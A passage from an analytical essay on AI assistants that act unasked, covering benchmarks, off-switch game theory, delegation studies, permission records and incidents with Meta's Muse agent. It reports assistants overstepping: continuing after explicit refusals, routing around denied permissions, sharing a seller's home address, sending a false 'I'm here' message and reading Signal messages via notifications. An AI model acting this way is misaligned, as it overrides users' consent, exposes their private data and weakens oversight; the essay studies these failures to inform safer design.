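The headline comparison, in which PRISM cut unwanted offers from 50% to 23%, should be discounted for good reason. The scores that Fu and colleagues list for the older models match those of Lu and colleagues to the second decimal place, although the two teams describe different judges, so the comparison probably mixes two standards. A fairer comparison is between PRISM's 23% and the 28% for DeepSeek-R1, the model it learned from. Human raters found a similar gap, with 26% for PRISM and 30% for DeepSeek-R1. An appendix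 also inverts the threshold, so that greater need makes the system less likely to offer help, and describes this as the default in the code. This casts doubt on at least the paper's combined scores for benefit and burden, and on how much of the improvement comes from the cost rule.

The variable threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events the model rates as 90% likely should happen about 90% of the time. When Fu and colleagues applied it to a model that they had not trained for this, it did worse than a fixed cut-off of 50%, with 32% unwanted offers against 28%. A team that adds a variable threshold to an off-the-shelf model may therefore make its assistant worse.

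Both studies also concern offers, which a user can turn down, whereas Maria can't turn down an invitation that Dana has already received. Before acting, the system would have to estimate whether Maria would approve after seeing the result, and neither study measured that.

### Needless help, missed help and ignored refusals

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models carry out their decisions on a simulated Android phone, in 64 tasks that came with no instruction. Each model knew the time, the place, what was on the screen and what the user had done before. It could act, ask or do nothing. Another language model played the user and answered questions from a profile that the tested model could not see. The tasks covered four invented people, so arriving at the office in the morning might call for a coffee order for one person and no action for another.

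Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model overall, handled 84% of the easy tasks correctly and 53% of the hard ones. Most of its 20 failures came from misjudging whether to help, with 12 unwarranted interventions and 4 cases of missed help. In another 3 it got lost in the phone's interface, and in 1 it continued after the user had said no.

The largest Qwen3.5 model stayed silent in 74% of the cases that called for silence, but it stepped in only 32% of the time when it should have, while Sonnet 4.6 did so 71% of the time. A single accuracy score would hide this difference, even though users would find the two assistants very different.

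The results on refusals are more worrying. Even the best model stopped after an explicit refusal only 83% of the time. The numbers are small, but a refusal is almost impossible to misread. The threshold calculation is useless if a clear "no" doesn't bring *p* close to zero.

### Too early and too much

An intervention can respond to a real need and still be unwelcome. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines why people reject help from newer models. The researchers built 400 scenarios around 50 invented people, each with email, calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet and stored files. In every scenario, a need emerges over four to six events. The researchers stopped the story at various points and let a model search the records, then respond or hold back. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, one annotator per response, and recorded what was wrong with those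 they rejected.

Annotators accepted 73% of responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, 70% from Claude Opus 5.5, and 57% from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights. Of the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too far. Help came too early almost three times as often as too late, and it was excessive about twice as often as it was insufficient.

At the same 623 points in the stories, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It gained 6 points from accepted interventions but lost 21 in cases where holding back was right, so its overall score was 15 points lower. Even when Gemini 3.8 Flash rightly held back, it had first run an average of 17 commands to look through the records.

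Looking things up generally seems to help. Among responses that only drew the user's attention to something, annotators accepted 59% when the model had read stored records or files and 41% when it hadn't. The gap shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moment in the same story and adjusted for differences between models. This is encouraging for designers because reading has no downside for the user except a loss of privacy, which they have usually given up already.

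Annotators rejected some actions with outside effects even though the timing was good, and in 76% of these cases they found the action excessive. In one family scenario, the records allowed the assistant to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator judged excessive.

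HALO probably underestimates the share of interventions that would be unwanted in ordinary use, because all its scenarios contain a genuine need, whereas most moments in a real day contain none. Its annotators also had similar backgrounds, so their judgments may not reflect how much people differ in the initiative they want from an assistant. Still, in both KnowU-Bench and HALO, the assistants more often did too much than too little, even though the two used different models, tasks and judges.

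### Why an unsure assistant gains by deferring

Suppose that the assistant has no wish except to benefit Maria. Would it leave the decision to her, or work around her? Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this question with a simple model of a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, *U*, may be positive or negative. It has three choices:

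- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth nothing.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it or switches the robot off.

The human knows what *U* is and chooses sensibly, so she allows the action only when *U* is positive. By waiting for her decision, the robot gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot lets itself be switched off because it learns something about its own goal from the human's decision.

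With the figures used for Maria, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*C*. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the meeting, waiting gains 1.8 units. At 99% it gains 0.29, at 99.9% only 0.03, and if the assistant were certain it would gain nothing. This is the same as the earlier calculation for asking, with the burden of the question set to zero. Under that assumption, an assistant should ask about everything it isn't certain of.

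Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count anything that bypasses the human's decision as the first choice in the game, even if it involves no tampering with a switch. An assistant that sends Dana an invitation without telling anyone has made that choice.

### Where the argument for deferring weakens

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the main results depend on feedback that places no burden on the human. In practice, questions do burden the user, and overconfidence then becomes dangerous. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Maria wants the meeting, but the assistant puts it at 99%. With the figures above, it books the meeting, expecting to leave her 1.7 units better off. The booking actually leaves her 1.1 units worse off on average, whereas a question would have left her 1.3 units better off. Hadfield-Menell and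 colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot did most good when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so simply making an assistant more doubtful can also make it less useful.

People also make mistakes when they answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve, they derive

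advantage of waiting = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *k*

Here *μ* is the robot's average estimate of *U*, and *σ*² measures its uncertainty. *r* is how closely the human's decisions follow what is good for her, and *k* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain or the human decides sensibly, but it will go ahead if it is confident and her decisions are erratic.

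The assistant's choice depends on its model of the human, which may be wrong. If it assumes that Maria answers 5% of its questions wrongly, it should act alone only when it is more than 99.6% confident, even when asking has no downside. If it assumes that she gets 30% wrong, that threshold falls to 97.1%. An assistant that reads her changes of mind as carelessness will therefore consult her less, and it will have an argument for doing so. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot may have and any pattern of human error, and reduces the choice to five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

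The assistant can also overlook something Maria might want. If it considers only which day suits her, and not that she may want to see her lawyer before replying, it can be properly uncertain about the day and still book a meeting she doesn't want at all.

Finally, the human in the original game knows everything she needs to judge the action. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. Neither knows both. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

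| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **New system** | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system does best to refuse and a user with the new one does best to approve, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy includes acting without the user's approval, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant's only goal is to benefit her.

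The question in this example is uninformative because the assistant can't say which system the code was for. If it could, the user would approve exactly the two good combinations, which is worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when an assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave the decision to the human. "Shall I book Dana for Thursday?" is a much weaker safeguard than the same question with Monday's email attached. But in some of the games they study, giving the human only a little more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, leads the best assistant to defer less often.

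### The case for acting unasked

The evidence so far has favoured restraint, but staying silent can also harm users. An assistant that only responds to requests can't help with a problem the user doesn't know about, such as a passport that will expire before a trip. Some problems also can't wait for the user to answer a question. Suppose someone starts spending money from Maria's account while she is asleep. If freezing her card would save her 500 and a needless freeze would cost her 20, the assistant should freeze it whenever the chance of fraud is above 20 / 520, or about 4%. An assistant that is 60% sure of fraud would therefore fail her badly by waiting for her to wake up.

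Questions also disrupt work more than they seem to. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If a user needs ten minutes to recover from a question about help that would save two, asking is worse than silence, however likely the user is to want the help. The choice is then between acting without interrupting and doing nothing, and acting may well be better for a small, reversible chore. People who face too many approval prompts also stop reading them, so needless questions make them more likely to miss the ones that matter.

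Asking more questions didn't reliably lead to better help. On the KnowU-Bench tasks with vague instructions, Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but got fewer tasks right. More restraint isn't always better, either. In HALO, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than the smaller, older Qwen3.5-9B at the same moments, and annotators accepted its responses at a rate 14 points higher.

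The evidence is also biased. When an assistant makes a bad suggestion, it can observe the rejection. But Tang and colleagues point out that when it stays silent, it can't observe whether the user needed help. Maria also won't complain about a warning she never knew she could have had. A product team that counts complaints will therefore see the annoyance caused by an assistant that speaks up too often, but miss much of the harm caused by one that speaks up too rarely.

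Good timing can recover much of this lost value. In a study of 65 people described by Bui and Evangelopoulos, 90% preferred a programming assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for a version that was always present. In another study, a system that learned when to delay its code suggestions raised their acceptance from 4.9% to 18.6%. Bui and Evangelopoulos also reviewed the public documentation of five widely used coding agents. They found no meaningful calculation of how much an interruption would disrupt the user, and no sign that the agents treat silence as a deliberate choice. If the documentation reflects how the agents work, they have little basis for deciding whether to speak, even though their makers have given them many ways to start working.

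The case for acting unasked is strongest where delay would do serious harm and a mistake is easy to reverse. It also covers a lot of work that changes nothing outside the assistant, such as checking a price, finding a document or preparing a draft. It doesn't cover Maria's meeting with Dana. Dana asked to talk before the end of the month, so waiting a few hours would do almost no harm, and Maria could answer a question about the meeting the next time she picks up her phone.

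## What people agree to when they delegate in advance

Maria could tick a box that lets her assistant book any meeting under an hour without asking her. She may be thinking of the weekly call with her team when she ticks it, but the permission also covers meetings with Dana, her landlord, a recruiter and anyone else who writes that it would be good to catch up. Many unrequested actions rely on standing permissions like this one, and whoever grants one agrees to actions that nobody has thought of yet.

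### Granting access with a task in mind

Even people who build software with coding agents, and answer permission requests all the time, may not fully understand what they are granting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk it through, described partial understanding or none. They could follow what they saw, such as changed files and logs, but some were unsure how the agent decided what to do or when to ask.

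Several of the interviewees' surprises arose because they had granted access with a particular task in mind. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and later found extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project. Neither agent had necessarily exceeded the access it was given. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers such cases because it defines a delegation failure as a departure from what users expected, rather than from the authority they granted.

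Refusals can be just as unclear. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. "No" can mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs what is in it", and a deny button doesn't distinguish the two.

Many respondents judged a request by whether it suited the task, and 67% were less likely to grant one that didn't. This is a sensible test for a coding agent, but Maria can't apply it to an unrequested action because she gave no task to compare it with. Also, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which an assistant like Maria's needs from the start.

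Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When OpenClaw acted without a preview, students regretted it even if they rated the result a success. They most wanted to approve its actions when it emailed a professor (4.65 out of 5), and they trusted it least on that task. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but caused less concern, probably because students could verify the agent's answer. Only one task involved email, so it's unclear from the study whether they minded more that the message was irreversible or that someone else would read it.

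### Goals, examples and rules

Maria can give permission by stating a goal ("keep up my professional contacts"), pointing to examples of invitations she has sent, writing a rule ("accept requests from colleagues"), or setting a limit ("no more than two bookings a week"). *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the form of a permission affects what people are willing to authorise.

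In one experiment, 597 Americans had to report ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, using one of three kinds of instruction.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | 95% |
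| By rule | State which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By example | Pick one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and his co-authors argue that setting a goal lets people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

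The 15% is close to chance. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have scored about 14%. Random choices among the three sets of examples would have scored 33%. The main findings also held when the researchers measured how high the reported rolls were, so the direction of the effect is sound, but the percentages exaggerate the differences between the forms. Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game about a shared danger.

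People accept things under a goal that they would hesitate to write down as a rule. Maria isn't trying to cheat anyone, but her wish to keep up with contacts is still weak evidence that she would approve a particular invitation. It seems reasonable to use goals to tell an assistant what to look for and rules to tell it what it may do, though nobody tested that combination in these experiments.

Examples have more advantages than the table suggests. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what the program would do after training on each set, the most common answers were accurate. Software can also learn from very few examples. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted people's decisions about sharing data with 67% accuracy without any record of their earlier choices, and one to four samples improved this by 10.8%. High-confidence predictions were right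 94% of the time. These results cover only decisions about data access, so an assistant that learns to send invitations this way would need its own test. Salerno and colleagues also found that people sometimes approve because they are tired or in a hurry, so past approvals can be poor examples.

### Rules that hand the decision back

Rules have a different weakness: people avoid making them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action. Another had a model review the actions and pass doubtful ones to the user. The third set rules in advance, choosing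 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Prompts during the day |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 60% | 18 |
| Model reviews, user decides doubtful cases | 54% | 10 |
| User's own standing rules | 40% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and then they approved two thirds of the overreach it proposed. Every request to read private information in the simulation was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked those requests without hurting the tasks, but only 10 of 35 participants chose one.

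That approval rate is high partly because anyone firmly against the agent reading private messages could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about it. This can't explain the lower total, because the 40% includes everything that "never" blocked. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model's reviews was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger.

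The result is evidence against treating "ask" as the cautious default and against assuming that a settings page protects people because they filled it in themselves. It doesn't show that rules are useless, because Yan's categories were broad. "Send or publish" covered both a necessary reply and a public post saying that the user was travelling. Narrower rules might lead more people to commit themselves, but Yan did not test them.

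### Control and responsibility

Delegation also changes how much people feel that an action is their own. In Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues' *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), 13 people with no particular flying expertise steered a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level the computer chose the heading, at the third it also dialled it in, and at the highest it did everything while they watched.

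After each block of trials, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. They also estimated the delay between the command and its result. People usually perceive this delay as shorter when they have acted deliberately, so psychologists use these estimates to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. On both measures, participants' sense of agency was weaker at each step up.

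At the three lower levels, participants pressed the same button. Pressing it felt less like their own action when the computer had chosen the heading, and even less so when the computer had also entered it. An "approve" button under a finished booking puts Maria in much the same position, and with a standing permission she doesn't press anything. The study was small. At the highest level, participants also timed the delay from a light instead of their own button press, which makes the change from the third level to the highest harder to interpret on that measure. Their direct ratings don't have this problem.

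Vague instructions may weaken the connection further. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, had people press a key to make a computer act for them. Participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. On reflection, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. "Any meeting under an hour" is a very unspecific instruction, so Maria may not think of Thursday's invitation as something she did, but Dana will think of it that way.

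*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among users of coding agents, who remain responsible for code they neither wrote nor followed closely. Less experienced participants tended to miss more hidden defects but were not correspondingly less confident. People may also check less when an action doesn't feel like theirs, but none of these studies tested that.

A product team also can't rely on users to say when they have lost control. Yan's participants reported a high level of control under all three permission designs, including the one that allowed the most overreach.

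### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An assistant with permission to act for Maria will also deal with companies that want her consent to other things. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design (dark patterns), such as pre-ticked boxes and hidden terms. They told an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a video creator. A confusingly worded checkbox led it to believe that the subscription required consent to personalised advertising, so it gave that consent without asking.

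The researchers then had 22 people complete eight tasks alone and supervise recorded videos of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Supervisors avoided manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. With pre-ticked boxes, 33% of people working alone avoided manipulation, compared with 80% of supervisors. Supervisors often avoided a trick without spotting it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

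But participants saw less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. With 176 tasks in each condition, that gap could be due to chance, but the interviews support it. Several people had looked only at the product the agent picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants also felt less in control, partly because the study let them pause or skip the video but not steer the agent. They were happy to hand over typing and searching, but they wanted to choose between several good options themselves. A standing permission to buy or book removes that choice unless the designer deliberately includes it.

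### Worse deals that went unnoticed

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded goods on people's behalf without supervision. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then negotiated 186 deals with one another, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting the employees. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

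Anthropic ran the market four times, though only one run counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

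People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's deals 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Rankings from 28 of these participants are better evidence, because they had each model once in the two mixed runs and saw the results of every run before ranking them. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and a difference of a few dollars is easy to miss. But most users of a real product would never see what another model would have got them.

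The instructions made less difference than the model. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard did not pay significantly less, and they sold for more mainly because they had asked for more to begin with. Users who grant a standing permission therefore also accept the quality of the agent. If a company later switches to a cheaper model, users will get worse results under the same permission, and they may have no way to tell.

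### Don't people delegate to human assistants just as loosely?

A busy manager may tell a new assistant to "keep my diary sensible" and think no more about it. That is as vague as any goal typed into an app, and the research partly supports the comparison. When Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions for the die task in plain language, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a second task, about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. People who order another person to act also feel less agency than when they act themselves, according to an experiment described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*

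The larger difference was in how the delegates behaved. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though complying earned them more. Language models complied about 60% of the time in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, a manager can safely be vague with someone who will refuse to act on a bad reading of the instruction.

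Human assistants also share more of the context. Someone who works beside Maria may have heard her sigh at Dana's name or seen her lawyer arrive. The software may have processed more of her email than any colleague will read, but it only has the information that reaches her apps.

A human delegate can also ask questions. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which one question would have prevented. Anthropic had ruled out such questions for the experiment and notes that agents shouldn't work this way in the real world. This difference between human and AI delegates is the easiest to remove, since software can ask whenever the user is available.

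Liability is much harder to assign for a software agent than for a human assistant. A human assistant who keeps misreading Maria may lose the job, and an employer usually knows who is responsible for what. With software agents, Tang, Chen and colleagues see a "responsibility vacuum" in which users, developers and the companies deploying the agent can all fail to take responsibility for the consequences. Anthropic says that the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. Until they do, loose delegation is riskier with software than with a person, even if the user gives both the same instruction.

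### Limits, expiry dates and previews

Managers usually give a new assistant more authority as they get to know each other, but Maria grants all of it on the first day by ticking a checkbox. A limit is the simplest substitute for that gradual trust, because it works even when the assistant has misunderstood her. If she allows two bookings a week with outsiders, and the most she can lose from one mistake is the 200 units assumed earlier, she can lose at most 400 units a week from these bookings. The $100 budget in Project Deal limited losses in the same way.

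In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81% were also more willing to grant access when its scope was clearly limited. This shows that limits make people more comfortable, but it doesn't show that limits reduce wrong actions. The agent that changed the wrong projects stayed inside the workspace it had been given, so a limit has to fit the task closely to prevent many wrong actions.

The case for expiry dates is weaker because none of these experiments tested them. Expiry dates make sense because people stop wanting things, and Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI already distinguish approval for one action from approval that lasts for a session or longer. But a third of the practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and people could start approving monthly renewals without thinking. Tying the expiry to an event, such as the end of Maria's contract with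 Dana, might give her a better reason to think about the renewal, though this is a guess that would be worth testing.

Designers can also show people concrete examples of future actions before asking for consent. The regrets of Pochampally's students support a preview just before an action, but not necessarily one weeks ahead. All of Yan's participants judged two sample actions in each category before the simulated day began. Those who then wrote rules still mostly chose "ask", and their outcomes matched their earlier judgements no better than in the group with model reviews. Because everyone saw the samples, we can't tell from the study whether the rules would have been worse without them.

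Previews can also mislead. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes research where people saw an agent's plan before it ran. This worked when the plan was good and the user stayed involved, but a plan that only looked plausible easily upset people's trust in the agent. A preview for Maria should therefore include cases she might refuse, such as invitations to a teammate, Dana and a recruiter. If she balks at the recruiter, she learns before anything goes wrong that "any meeting under an hour" was too broad, and the product can offer a narrower rule. Yan proposes similar previews and narrower rules, but nobody has yet shown that they lead to better permissions.

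## Keeping unrequested actions within what was permitted

Suppose Maria does write a narrow rule that lets her assistant book meetings only with the four people on her team. Dana isn't on the team, but the assistant has read years of Maria's email and estimates a 97% chance that Maria would welcome a meeting with her. That was high enough to act on in some of the earlier examples, but Maria's rule still forbids booking the meeting.

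Tang and colleagues resolve this by separating belief from permission. The assistant has a belief about what Maria would agree to, which it revises whenever it learns something. A separate record, which they call a permission ledger, lists what she has agreed to, and only a verified act of consent may change it. The ledger determines which actions are available, and the assistant weighs benefits and harms only among those. If it is 97% sure Maria would agree but has no permission, it can ask her or wait, but it can't book.

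### What a permission record holds

An entry in the record names an object, a purpose, an action and an expiry date. Maria's rule might look like this:

| Field | Maria's entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Her work calendar |
| Purpose | Meetings with her own team |
| Action | Create events of up to an hour and invite the participants |
| Expiry | 31 December |

A check against such a record could run as follows:

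1. The model proposes an action, such as inviting Dana for Thursday.
2. A separate program looks for an unexpired entry that matches the object, the purpose and the action.
3. If it finds one, the action goes ahead. If it doesn't, the program blocks the action or puts it to Maria.
4. If Maria agrees, the program confirms that the answer came from her and adds an entry for what she agreed to.

Tang and colleagues write the last step as an update rule:

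next record = *K*(current record, action taken, verified permission event)

*K* is a fixed procedure, and a permission event is a consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal. Neither the model's estimate of what Maria wants nor her ordinary behaviour is an input to *K*. If she accepts six bookings in a row and tells her sister she wishes someone would run her diary, the assistant can learn a lot about her, but the record doesn't change. The system therefore can't treat her silence as consent and expand its own powers each time she doesn't complain about a booking.

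A program can exactly compare some of these fields, such as dates, files and commands. Checking the purpose takes judgement, because the same calendar command can create either a team meeting or a lunch with a recruiter. If the model proposing the booking also judges its purpose, Maria is again relying on that model's beliefs.

Under a rule this strict, an assistant without permission to freeze Maria's card would have to wait for her to wake up while a thief spends her money. Adding a few emergency permissions in advance seems a better fix than letting very high confidence replace permission in such cases, at least for actions that are easy to reverse. Relying on confidence fails when the model is overconfident, which is when Maria most needs the limit.

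### The permission rules of Muse and dots

Meta has described a system for Muse that resembles such a record. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed it assuming the agent would make mistakes and attackers would sometimes reach it through the data it reads, for example with instructions hidden in an email. Each user's cloud computer therefore has two separate parts. The agent works in one, where even full administrator rights don't give it such rights over the rest of the machine. The safety services run in the other. The agent never sees the user's real passwords, and everything it does in the outside world passes through a program called Sentinel, which it can't override.

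Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or asks the user to approve it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users can grant reading and writing permissions separately and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. This covers most of what Tang and colleagues want in a record, though a task is only a rough substitute for a purpose. Mathrubhumi lists transferring funds, completing purchases and sending emails among the actions that Sentinel halts. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a prompt, because Meta's executives worry that people asked to approve every small step will do so reflexively.

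OpenAI leaves more of this to the user, who sets the limits within which a dot may act first and report afterwards. Anthropic promises that Duet will check before acting, which is the simplest of the three rules and excludes most unrequested actions.

A separate gate such as Sentinel is a stronger safeguard than a promise about how a model will behave, because it still works when the model's judgement fails. But it can only enforce the permissions that exist, so if one is too broad, the gate will let the wrong action through every time.

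### The keyboard sale

TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. He had seen Meta advertise this use, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026). He entered his home address as the pickup location but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

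On Saturday 26 September a buyer called Usman asked about a keyboard that Robb had listed for 15 Canadian dollars. Robb later posted screenshots of the conversation, and CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！”曝Meta Muse「替人办事」翻车* reconstructs the timing from them. Each message made sense only if something about Robb was true, though the screenshots don't show what Muse estimated at each step.

| Message from Robb's account | What had to be true |
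|---|---|
| The keyboard is still available | The listing was current |
| The low offer is acceptable | Robb preferred a quick sale to a better price |
| It is pickup only, at this address | Any buyer who agreed a price could have his address |
| Come between eight and ten this evening | Robb would be at home and willing to see a stranger |
| "yep I'm here!" | Robb was at home when Usman arrived |

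Usman drove for half an hour with his wife and daughter and reached the building at about 9.15, but Robb was out. Usman waited about 20 minutes, left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad review. About an hour later, he received an apology from Robb's account, which claimed that Robb had been tied up. Bot Mutiny and IT之家 say Muse sent this message too, while CSDN attributes it to Robb.

The accounts agree that Robb knew nothing about the sale while Usman stood outside. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, says Robb learned of it afterwards from Muse. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, says he learned within a day of handing over the listings. Bot Mutiny says Robb did not write to Usman himself until 24 hours after the visit. By then it was too late to undo the wasted journey or the disclosure of the address.

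Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. Muse replied that he was right and that it should not have happened. How much protection this gave him depends on where the instruction went. If it changed the permission record, the gate would stop the next pickup whatever the model inferred. If it was only a sentence in a chat, the model could still misjudge whether it applied, and in KnowU-Bench even the best model stopped after an explicit refusal only 83% of the time. (A later section covers how corrections can be made to last.)

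### Did Muse overstep, or had Robb allowed it?

Sood reports that David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied to Robb publicly, saying he had contacted Robb privately to investigate. Singleton added that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Those findings did not establish what happened in Robb's case. Sood concluded that Muse might have exceeded its permissions or might have done exactly what Robb had authorised.

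Later evidence favours the second reading. On 20 October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reported Robb's explanation that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the pickup. He had expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited. Robb had little reason to invent an explanation that makes him partly responsible, so it is probably true.

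Muse had some reason to share the address, since someone who lists an item for pickup and enters a collection address wants a buyer to have that address eventually. But Robb seems to have thought that he would still decide which buyer got it and when. The setting, as he describes it, covered sending messages on Marketplace, which includes both a reply that the keyboard is available and a reply with his home address and a time to call.

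This reading is more worrying for designers than a malfunction. Meta could repair the gate if Muse had broken a rule. But if the rule allowed the pickup, the gate worked as designed and a stranger still came to Robb's building at night, so a more obedient model wouldn't have prevented the visit.

The message "yep I'm here!" was false, so neither reading excuses it. Permission to send messages doesn't make them true, so a permission record would not have caught this error. A rule against stating the user's location without checking it might have caught it.

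### Notifications as a way into private messages

In November, Reuters reported on a broader set of complaints, drawn from more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about things Muse had done without being asked (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). Muse reminded one employee, who used it on her personal phone, to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She was certain she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

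Reuters then reproduced this with help from Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it took them from the notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Connector, Meta's tool for linking apps, and relied on permissions from the initial set-up. Because the testers asked for the messages, the tests show what Muse could access but not how often it reads them unprompted.

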